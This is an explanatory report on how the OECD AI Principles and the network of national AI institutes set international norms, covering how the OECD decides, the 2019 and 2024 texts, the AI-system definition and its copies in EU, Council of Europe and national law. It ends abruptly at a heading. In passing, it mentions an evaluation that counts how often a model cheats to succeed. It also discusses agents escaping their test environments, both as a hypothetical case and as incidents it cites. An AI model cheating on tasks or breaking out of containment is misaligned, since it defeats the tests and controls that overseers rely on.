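# The OECD and the network of national AI institutes as places where international AI norms are set

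## What the OECD and the national AI institutes are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries and headquarters in Paris. Its members use it to compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards in fields such as tax, education and, since 2016, artificial intelligence. National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. The first opened in Britain in November 2023. Together, the OECD and the institutes write many of the AI rules that governments share, nearly all of which are voluntary.

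### How the OECD decides, and what it can adopt

Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in December 1960, turning an older body for Europe's economic recovery into one with wider membership. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (OECD, 1960) sets out economic aims: growth, employment, financial stability and world trade. Membership has since almost doubled, though China and India are not members. The OECD is in accession talks with eight more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand.

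The OECD's Council makes its decisions. Every member and the European Union have a representative on the Council, and the Secretary-General chairs it. Below it, the OECD has more than 300 committees and other bodies, where national officials and outside specialists work on texts. A secretariat of more than 3,500 staff supports them with research. The Digital Policy Committee is responsible for AI and has had a Working Party on AI Governance since 2022.

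The OECD describes the Council as deciding by consensus, but the treaty rule is slightly looser. Each member has one vote, and a text needs the "mutual agreement of all the Members", so a single objection can block it. A member can also abstain, and the text then passes and applies to the other members. Drafters who want to avoid both objections and abstentions therefore have a reason to keep the wording general.

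The Council usually adopts either Decisions or Recommendations. By the OECD's definitions, a Decision legally binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, though under the treaty it binds a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Recommendations have no legal force, but the OECD describes them as a "political commitment" that carries "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". Adherents are OECD members, plus any non-members that have signed up to the text.

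The OECD sorts its remaining instruments into three categories. The first is outcome documents, which governments adopt at a ministerial or similar meeting in their own names rather than through the Council, usually to set out long-term goals. The second is international agreements, which bind their parties. The third is a mix of arrangements and understandings, such as a text on officially supported export credits. The OECD's own counts of its instruments since 1961, across all five categories, range from around 460 to more than 500.

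For AI, the OECD Council chose to issue a Recommendation. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for the people and organisations that build and run AI systems and five recommendations to governments, none of which carries penalties. Only governments adhere to it, but it also calls on "all AI actors" to put the principles into practice, so it sets expectations for companies that never signed it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI instruments, describes it as addressed to governments and not to individual persons, which is right about who made the commitment but not about everyone the text addresses.

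### Norms and soft law

A norm is a shared expectation about how governments or companies should act, whether or not any law backs it. The political scientist Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of neckties, which most people would not choose to wear but do when the occasion demands it. Soft law is a written international commitment that is not legally binding. It is like a dress code printed on an invitation. A guest who accepts has more or less agreed to it, but no court would enforce it. Hard law is legally binding, like a uniform clause in an employment contract.

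Writing down an expectation does not make anyone share it. Finnemore argues that the US government created no norm against commercial cyber espionage by preaching against it, and that one began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20, the group of large economies, signed on. The Council's 2019 vote likewise showed only that member governments could agree on a text. Separate evidence is needed to show whether AI companies, or even the governments themselves, feel any obligation to follow it.

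Finnemore also separates norms from principles. A norm links particular actors to particular behaviour, while a principle may state a goal and leave open who has to do what. One sentence in the OECD's text states that AI actors should apply systematic risk management at every phase of a system's life, which could become a norm if enough of them came to accept it. Another states only that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate" so that people can override or shut down a harmful system. It doesn't specify who must provide those mechanisms, so it is still only a goal. Finnemore thinks such vagueness is part of what makes principles politically attractive, because it "allows some fudging about behavioral obligations".

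States routinely negotiate important final agreements at length and then declare them non-binding. In *International Soft Law*, the law professors Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out how odd this would look in business. Firms sign non-binding letters of intent on the way to a contract, but large firms rarely leave an important final agreement unenforceable.

Speed is one reason. The expert group that scoped the OECD's AI principles first met in September 2018, and the Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. As of March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but it still bound nobody. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because it leaves out the time spent drafting the treaty. Finnemore notes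 that a political agreement also needs no vote in the US Senate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that AI soft law is faster to develop and more plentiful than hard law, citing one survey that identified more than 600 soft-law programmes.

Another reason for governments to choose a weaker promise is that it takes less bureaucratic work, but Guzman and Meyer put more weight on the losses when a state breaks its promise. In an ordinary contract dispute, damages move money from one side to the other. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, but its partners do not gain what it loses, and if they retaliate, they harm themselves too. Governments that expect some violations may therefore be better off as a group with a weaker promise.

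Soft law also leaves states room to change course and to differ from one another. Guzman and Meyer expect states to prefer it when they are unsure whether a rule will still suit them later. This describes AI fairly well. For example, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that the Recommendation applies to systems that generate content. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that it remains up to each state to turn an international soft-law commitment into its own law.

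States that make soft commitments give up some of the pressure to comply. Breaking a soft commitment has milder consequences, so on Guzman and Meyer's account more states will break it, including opportunists who hope that everyone else will keep cooperating. This loss is easy to exaggerate for promises between governments, since treaties often go unenforced too. Finnemore gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the UN convention on discrimination against women. The loss seems larger when soft commitments are compared with domestic law. A state can use a statute to force a company to comply, but it cannot use a Recommendation that way until a legislature or regulator takes it up.

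### What an AI institute does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. A frontier model from 2023 is no longer one today, because newer models are more capable. Developers do not program such a model's abilities one by one and cannot infer them from its design, so somebody has to test for them.

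An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or tends to do. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's network. Testers might build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model hacking tools and a time limit, and record how far it gets over many attempts. The result depends heavily on their choices. With poor tools or clumsy instructions, the model may fail at something it could do with better ones, and the test will then understate the danger. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation." To evaluate tendencies, they might put the model in a situation where cheating would help it succeed and count how often it cheats.

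An AI institute is a government body that runs evaluations like these and works on improving them. The names vary. Canada and Singapore each have an AI safety institute, France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, and Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

The British institute was the first. Its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, dates to April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though the institute is usually, and mostly rightly, traced to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the new institute on 26 October, a week before the summit closed, according to a letter to Parliament from the responsible minister, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The summit added partners. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*,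 issued on 2 November, named the United States, Singapore and the company Google DeepMind among those that had agreed to work with it.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI safety, while 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to a later account by the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Sunak wanted the institute to test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute began small, with two dozen researchers working inside the science ministry the following February (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It was not a regulator, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted in describing the new British, American and Singaporean bodies.

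### Who belongs to both

The institutes now work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which governments agreed to create at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, most of which also belong to the OECD.

| Network member | Place in the OECD | Adherent to the AI Recommendation? |
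|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Republic of Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Members | Yes |
| European Union | Takes part in the work without being a member | Probably |
| Singapore | Non-member | Yes |
| Kenya | Non-member | Not in December 2023, and probably not since |

Singapore's status is clear. The OECD (2024) named eight non-member Adherents as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

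Kenya has probably not joined the Recommendation, though the evidence is indirect. It was not among those eight non-members, but the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number of non-members at ten, which leaves one newcomer besides Saudi Arabia to identify. That newcomer is most likely the EU. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a total of 47 Adherents, one more than the 38 members and the eight non-members combined, and the EU would account for the difference. Kenya is also missing from the list of current members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that joined forces with the OECD in 2024, in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

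Kenya was a late addition to the Network too. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a think-tank commentary, observed that the membership closely matched the Seoul signatories, except that Kenya was added and Germany and Italy were represented only through the EU.

The OECD and the Network share many members but mostly do different jobs. The OECD mainly defines terms, states principles and keeps a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries. The institutes mainly agree on methods of measurement, such as how to set up and score a test so that a result from Singapore is comparable with one from London. Under the Recommendation, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe", but the document sets no threshold and prescribes no test. Checking a particular model against those words requires a method of the kind the institutes work on. The two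 roles overlap somewhat, since the OECD also develops indicators and the Network also publishes written guidance.

### Timeline, 2019 to November 2026

- May 2019: The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on AI.
- June 2019: G20 leaders welcome AI principles drawn from it.
- February 2020: The OECD launches its AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI.
- June 2020: The Global Partnership on AI begins work, with the OECD as host.
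- 2 November 2023: Britain launches its AI Safety Institute at the close of the Bletchley summit.
- 8 November 2023: The OECD Council revises its definition of an AI system.
- 3 May 2024: OECD ministers revise the Recommendation more broadly.
- May 2024: Governments at the Seoul summit agree to form a network of institutes.
- July 2024: The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD combine their AI work.
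- November 2024: The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- June 2025: Saudi Arabia's adherence to the Recommendation becomes public.
- December 2025: The Network drops "safety" from its name, and Britain becomes its coordinator.
- February 2026: More than eighty states and organisations endorse a declaration at the New Delhi AI summit.
- July 2026: The Network meets in Seoul as it completes its first best-practice guidance.

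## How the OECD AI Principles were written and revised

The OECD began working on AI in 2016 with a forum on the technology's future. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form a group of experts to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. The committee wanted a draft Recommendation in 2019, and the Council adopted one in May of that year.

### From expert group to Council

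Governments and the OECD's advisory bodies nominated most of the experts, and a few others were invited, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. The OECD membership list has 55 names. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33, though several of these were academics. Business had four seats, trade unions two, the civil society advisory council two and the technical community one. The 13 invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI.

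The countries represented in the group differed from those that signed the Principles. Russia had two delegates and the United Arab Emirates one, yet neither country was among the Adherents in December 2023. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first signatories as the 36 countries that were then OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. None of those six had anyone in the group, and neither did China or India.

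The AIGO expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The first meeting was in Paris, and the Emirati AI ministry hosted the last at the World Governments Summit. Two subgroups worked on what counts as an AI system and what stages its lifecycle has. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that would receive its work.

The experts could shape the scope and the concepts, but they had no vote on the legal text. The OECD says their final paper "informed" the draft. National delegates on the committee turned it into a Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Delegates had the most freedom to rewrite the text at this stage. The Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May, though any member could still have blocked it there.

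With two of the 55 seats, the unions did fairly well in getting their requests into the 2019 text. TUAC had asked for a right of explanation, funding for workers who lose tasks to AI, a role for collective bargaining, and obligatory simulation and validation when developers test AI. The text contains something close to the first: people whom a system harms should get plain information about the factors and logic behind its decision. It also includes a "fair transition for workers", through training and social dialogue, but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. It covers collective bargaining only by implication, under "internationally recognised labour rights", and omits obligatory validation.

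The G20 took up the text within three weeks. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8–9 June and attached a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. The G20 (2019) described these principles as non-binding and drawn from the OECD Recommendation. G20 leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. The five principles are the OECD's almost word for word. In the annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" them but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a text without endorsing it. The annex also leaves out the OECD's definitions, so the G20 did not agree on a definition of an AI system.

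China and Russia, both G20 members, thereby accepted a text under which AI actors should respect "human rights and democratic values". A government gives up very little by accepting those words if it interprets them in its own way. G20 digital ministers later supported both sections, but each country was to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", according to the declaration reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*.

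### What the ten provisions ask for

Most of the principles address "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The first principle addresses "stakeholders", a wider group that also includes people affected by AI. The table gives the provisions as they have stood since May 2024.

| Provision | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders should steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet, such as less inequality. |
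| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI actors should respect these values and put safeguards in place, such as human oversight. |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with AI, describe what it can and cannot do, and help those it harms to challenge its output. |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work properly without unreasonable risk, and people should be able to override or retire them. |
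| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors should answer for their systems, keep them traceable and manage their risks. |
| 2.1 Research and development | Governments should consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment, including in open datasets. |
| 2.2 An inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Governments should foster access to data, computing power, networks and shared knowledge. |
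| 2.3 An interoperable governance and policy environment | Governments should allow controlled trials of AI systems, review their rules and make them compatible with other countries' rules. |
| 2.4 Human capacity and the labour market | Governments should help people gain AI skills and support workers whom AI displaces. |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Governments should work together, including with developing countries, on technical standards and comparable indicators. |

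The safety principle, 1.4, has three clauses. The first is that systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk throughout their lives, whether in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" or other adverse conditions. A developer therefore can't excuse a failure just by showing that the customer broke the instructions, if that misuse was foreseeable. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the principle doesn't define how much.

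Under the second clause, people should be able to safely override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", even if they have caused no harm. The third clause is about information integrity, which roughly means people's ability to find accurate information from a variety of sources.

Principle 1.5, on accountability, also has three parts. First, AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, according to their roles. In its report to the Council on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) explains that this includes demonstrating responsibility through actions and, after a bad outcome, acting to get a better one. The second part is traceability. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications, for example, should be able to establish afterwards which data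 and decisions led to a refusal. Third, AI actors should manage risks systematically at each phase of a system's life and co-operate with suppliers and users to do so. The principle does not identify to whom AI actors are accountable, which could be a regulator, a court, a customer or the public.

### The definition of an AI system

The OECD Council changed the definition of an AI system before the review due in 2024. The committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November, in time for the EU and the Council of Europe to use it in their own texts. The table compares the 2019 wording with its replacement.

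| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How the system works | It "can … make" its outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
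| Independence and change | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varying "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

Under the 2019 wording, a person had to define the system's objectives. This fits a route planner, but a chatbot learns much of its behaviour from training text, and nobody writes down every goal it ends up pursuing, so its developer could have argued that it fell outside the definition. Adding "content" to the list of outputs closes a similar gap, because a generated picture isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision.

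The OECD says the new phrase about input emphasizes the role of input, which can come from humans or machines. The verb "infers" arguably matters more. The 2019 definition could be read to cover a payroll program that follows hand-written rules, since it also makes decisions towards human-defined objectives. Systems that have to infer how to produce their outputs are a narrower class, although the definition leaves open where inference begins.

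"Physical" replaced "real" for clarity and to match other international texts. The mention of adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing after release, such as a recommendation engine that learns from clicks. Test results from launch day may therefore not describe such a system a year later.

### The May 2024 revision

The rest of the text changed on 3 May 2024. According to the report to the Council, it was "fit for purpose overall" but needed updates, mainly because of generative AI. By then there were 47 adherents, "now including the EU" (OECD press release, 2024).

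According to the report, the override clause responds to discussions at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 about humans losing control of AI systems. The 2019 text included "capacity for human determination" as a safeguard, but did not mention repairing or retiring a system that misbehaves.

The safety principle already covered foreseeable misuse. The revision also added misuse to principle 1.2, which concerns human rights and democratic values. AI actors should now have safeguards against uses outside a system's intended purpose and against deliberate or accidental misuse. The report gives cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of deliberate misuse.

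The revision added information integrity in two places. Principle 1.2, on respecting human rights and democratic values, now includes addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, and 1.4 has the new clause on mechanisms. The report justifies this partly by the priorities governments had listed, but the evidence for those priorities is thin. The note under its chart of risks gives seven respondents, and the one under the matching chart of opportunities gives seventeen. One of these numbers may be a misprint, but both are less than half of the 46 Adherents.

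The 2019 text already covered risk management across the lifecycle, under safety. The OECD moved it to accountability, together with traceability, saying that both apply to every principle. In the list of risks, it changed "bias" to "harmful bias" and added labour rights and intellectual property rights. AI actors should now also adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for companies' duty to avoid and address harm.

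After this tidying, no sentence in the safety principle names anyone who has to act. In 2019, two of its three clauses began with "AI actors should". Both were moved out, and the two that replaced them begin with "Mechanisms should". The duty arguably survives, because principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting "the above principles" and the Recommendation says to consider the principles as a whole, but a reader has to put it together from two places.

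The main addition for governments is interoperable governance, in Principle 2.3. National rules may differ, but they should be compatible enough that a company can follow one country's rules without breaking another's. Governments should also prefer "outcome-based approaches", which set a goal and allow different ways of reaching it.

The environmental change is small. Principle 1.1 already mentioned "protecting natural environments", and the revision added "environmental sustainability" to the list of aims. The report discusses AI's energy and water use and interprets the principle as endorsing energy-efficient designs, though the principle does not mention energy.

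### What consensus does to the wording

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the ten provisions of 2019, always in the recommendations to governments. It occurs seven times in the current provisions, including twice in the principles for AI actors. The revision also introduced the phrases "where feasible and useful" and "where technically feasible".

Such qualifiers are to be expected in a body where a single member can block a text. A government worried about an awkward case doesn't need to object if the wording lets it treat that case as an exception. The OECD's report of April 2024 described the proposed override and information-integrity mechanisms without a qualifier, and nine days later ministers adopted both with one. This is only weak evidence that the qualifiers were added to avoid objections, because the report summarised the proposals and the draft itself may already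 have included them.

Some of these phrases are harmless. A spam filter doesn't need an emergency decommissioning procedure, and a rule requiring one would be unreasonable.

The change to the transparency principle is harder to defend. Under the 2019 version, AI actors were to enable people harmed by a system to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and the logic behind it, subject to context and the state of the art. Under the 2024 version, people harmed by a system should still get information that lets them challenge its output, but that information no longer has to be plain or cover the logic. Everyone the system affects, not only those it harms, should now get plain information about data sources, factors and logic, though only "where feasible and useful". The OECD calls this a clarification, but for someone refused a loan it looks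 more like a loss, because the bank can now answer that an explanation wasn't feasible.

The override clause is a good test of how much the wording still excludes. A company would breach it on any reading if it built and ran an AI system that controlled industrial machinery, learned that the system was injuring workers, and had no means of stopping it. No other company could be blamed, the harm would plainly be undue, and nobody could seriously argue that a stop mechanism was inappropriate.

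Cases that are more likely to occur are much less clear:

- A developer can shut its system down, but doing so takes two days. The clause contains no time limit.
- A hospital runs a model that it bought from a developer through a cloud provider. Each of the three can say that the mechanism was for one of the others to provide.
- A company publishes a model for anyone to download. Each user can switch off their own copy, but the developer can't recall the rest. It is unclear whether the "system" can then be overridden.
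- An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, gets out of its test environment before staff stop it. The safety principle covers a system's entire lifecycle, which by the OECD's definition includes testing. But the mechanism existed and eventually worked.

The last case is plausible. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, from December 2026, notes that recent incidents of agents escaping their test environments have intensified the debate about AI risk. The clause does not specify who is responsible, how fast the stop should work or how much harm is undue, so someone who wanted to use it against a developer after such an incident would first have to settle these points.

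### Is the text too general?

Some of the governments that signed the Recommendation have made this complaint too. When asked for the 2024 report what difficulties they faced, they said the main one was that the principles were too high-level and wide-ranging to turn into practical measures. Several wanted the OECD to translate the principles into technical standards and certification. One thought more work might be needed to assess how well the principles deal with frontier systems.

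The OECD replies that the principles were acceptable to so many because they are general. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the revision, argues that non-binding, flexible wording lets governments with different legal systems adapt the principles at a pace they can manage. The record partly supports this. The G20 could hardly have adopted a detailed text in under three weeks, and much of the detail did come later. After the 2024 revision, for example, the OECD produced due diligence guidance on responsible AI for companies.

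The same post goes further and calls the principles "actionable, clear standards", which is hard to reconcile with what governments had just told the OECD. The post also says that the drafters used terms such as "fairness" instead of "ethics" because the meaning of "ethics" varies between cultures, but so does the meaning of "fairness".

A long list of Adherents is also weak evidence of success, because governments can adopt a text that excludes little without changing anything. The definition of an AI system is one of the most exact parts of the Recommendation, yet lawmakers have copied it widely, so precision doesn't always prevent adoption. But a definition doesn't require anyone to do anything, which makes it easier to agree on than a time limit for shutting down a dangerous system. The OECD is probably right that it could not have had both 47 adherents and strict duties in one document.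 The later guidance therefore has to cover what the principles leave out, and governments did not sign up to that guidance when they adhered in 2019.

The official text lists no revision after 3 May 2024, and there appears to be no public proposal for a new one. The OECD has so far fitted newer technology into the existing wording. For instance, its paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) maps the features of AI agents onto the 2023 definition. The committee's next report to the Council is due by May 2029. A review of this kind led to the 2024 changes.

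## How OECD wording enters national and international law

Lawmakers have borrowed the definition of an AI system more directly than anything else in the Recommendation. In a law, the definition determines which products are subject to the law's duties. The OECD wrote its definition for a text without penalties, where an unclear boundary does little harm. Once the same words are in a statute, a court may have to decide whether a particular product meets the definition.

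### One sentence in three texts

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties directly on companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind the states that ratify it. The table compares their definitions with the OECD's.

| Element | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Council of Europe convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | Same | Same |
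| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Same as the OECD |
| Adaptiveness | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Same as the OECD |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | Same |
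| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | Same |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |

The AI Act departs from the OECD text mainly by making autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system. The OECD text mentions autonomy in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ, so a system with none could arguably still qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some autonomy as a necessary condition under the Act, which excludes systems designed to work only under full manual control. This condition excludes very little, because under the guidelines a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly.

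The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system combines wording from the OECD's 2019 and 2023 definitions. It keeps the 2019 phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", although the OECD dropped "designed to operate" in 2023.

A model that stops learning once it is released is still an AI system under all three texts. The European Commission draws the same conclusion from the word "may" in the EU AI Act's phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

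In the Act's preamble, *Recital 12*, as reproduced by the European Commission, also states that the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The OECD's definition excludes such systems only through the word "infers". Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not themselves create duties or exemptions.

The convention's one change, from "can" to "may", is probably stylistic. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, does not discuss it and describes the treaty's definition as aligned with the AI Act's. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that the drafters took the OECD's definition of 8 November 2023, partly to harmonise terms across countries. States that join may specify the definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope", so it serves as a minimum.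 The treaty itself applies only to systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention does not yet bind anyone because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Twenty states and the EU have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

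### Looser copies in national and state law

National legislatures have been less faithful. Some copied the 2019 wording and never updated it, and South Korea's combines pieces of both versions.

| Law | Wording it resembles | Main departures | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | OECD 2019, almost word for word | Keeps "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments" | Keeps the gap for chatbots that the OECD closed in 2023 |
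| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | OECD 2023 | Leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness | A system needs no autonomy to qualify, so the definition is slightly wider than the EU's |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Parts of both | Refers to a given objective and to real and virtual environments, as in 2019, but also to inference and adaptability, as in 2023; omits "content" | A system must also be "AI-based", which depends on a separate definition of AI |

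South Korea's Act adds a step by first defining artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning and understanding language, and then defining an AI system as a system based on it. A product that infers predictions from data could therefore fall outside the definition if a court thought that its software implemented no human intellectual ability. The Act's list of outputs also omits the OECD's word "content", but this matters less because the list is open-ended and the Act defines generative AI separately.

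Colorado's legislature had already used the same sentence as Texas in its 2024 law on AI in consequential decisions, with the outputs in the same alphabetical order. Texas lawmakers may well have taken it from Colorado without reading the OECD text, in which case the OECD's influence on the Texas law would be indirect.

Countries with close ties to the OECD don't always copy its wording. Japan is a member and hosted the G20 meeting that took up the OECD's AI principles, but its 2025 law on promoting AI has its own definition, based on technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement.

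### A sales forecast at the boundary

Suppose a bakery wants to know how many loaves to bake tomorrow. Its software could simply average last week's sales, or it could use linear regression. With linear regression, a programmer decides that the forecast will have the form *loaves = a + b × temperature*, and the computer picks the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past sales. If *a* is 200 and *b* is −3, the forecast for a 20-degree day is 140 loaves.

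Both tools are machine-based, have an explicit objective, and turn an input into a prediction that influences how much bread there is the next morning. Whether they are AI systems depends on whether they infer how to produce that prediction. The average probably doesn't, since a person specified the whole calculation. The regression is more likely to qualify, because the computer worked out from data what numbers to use. On an ordinary reading of the OECD's wording, and therefore of the Council of Europe's and Texas's, the regression is probably an AI system. Even the average arguably qualifies under the US federal law of 2020, because the opening sentence of its definition requires only that a system can "make predictions". Under South Korea's definition, the answer depends on whether fitting two numbers is "learning".

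The preamble to the EU's AI Act seems to count regression as AI, since it describes inference as including the ability to derive models from data. But the European Commission's guidelines exclude any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, even if the system technically uses machine learning. One example is a shop's forecast of daily sales made by predicting an average. The guidelines also exclude "linear or logistic regression methods", in a sentence about systems that speed up mathematical optimisation. It is hard to tell whether this excludes all regression or only regression used for that purpose.

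The guidelines' reasoning for excluding these models is weak. They concede that the models can infer, but exclude them for not going beyond "basic data processing", even though the Act's preamble says that the capacity to infer does go beyond it. The guidelines add that long-established use may be a sign that a system is basic, which makes a technique's age a reason not to call it AI. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to the treatment of logistic regression. It points out that officials can use the method to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and argues that it remains within the Act. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds the line between inferring and inferring "in a narrow manner" unclear, and warns that courts and market authorities might not follow the guidelines.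 They don't have to, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The OECD interprets its own wording more broadly than the European Commission does in at least one case. An OECD blog post on the definition discusses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of an AI system that got its knowledge from human engineers and found good moves by reasoning about future positions. The Commission excludes chess programs that search ahead and score positions by human-written rules, and Deep Blue was roughly that kind of program.

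The Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, and a bakery's bread forecast would almost certainly be among them. But the same regression can score people who apply for housing benefit, a use that the Act treats as high-risk. The definition of AI therefore decides whether such a system carries a full set of duties under the Act or none. The European Commission's 2021 proposal named "statistical approaches" among the techniques that made software AI, according to AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, and would clearly have covered the regression. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, warned that a narrower definition would water the law down. The employers' federation BusinessEurope called the narrowing "highly positive".

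### What a shared definition settles

A company that sells the same software in several markets has to decide in each one whether AI law applies. If the definitions match, its lawyers can do most of that work once. A shared definition also lets governments compare incident reports and statistics without first checking that they are counting the same things. But as the chess example shows, two bodies can use the same wording and still disagree about what it covers.

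The duties that follow are not shared. Take the regression that scores benefit claims, and assume that it counts as an AI system everywhere:

- In the EU it would be high-risk, so its developer would need to manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight.
- In South Korea, decisions about eligibility for public services are on the list of "high-impact" uses, which brings duties to inform users and manage risk.
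- In Texas, the law mainly forbids developing or using AI with certain intentions, such as unlawful discrimination. A tool that discriminated by accident would be much harder to reach.
- Under the 2020 US federal law nothing would follow for the developer, because that law organises research and government coordination.

The convention gives states a similar choice about private companies. States must address the risks from companies' AI, but the Council of Europe explains that they may do so by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking other measures, including voluntary ones. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

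The EU's choice may leave a gap. In the declaration recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU undertakes to apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The two laws share a definition, which the EU may not narrow when applying the convention. But if the Commission's guidelines are right, a company's regression model falls outside the Act, and so outside the main instrument the EU intends to use to meet its obligations under the convention. Other EU legislation, such as data protection law, could fill some of the gap, and neither the guidelines nor the convention's explanatory report is authoritative.

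Legislators can also change a law's reach without changing the definition it shares with the OECD. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the definition of an AI system but rewrote that of "safety component", a term that determines whether AI built into products such as machinery is high-risk. Components used solely for convenience or to optimise performance no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

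The shared definition matters even less for frontier models. The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" in a separate chapter with its own concepts, and the European Commission's guidelines do not cover how such models relate to AI systems. A developer can therefore learn little from the OECD definition about which duties apply to the kind of model that AI institutes test.

### Which way the influence ran

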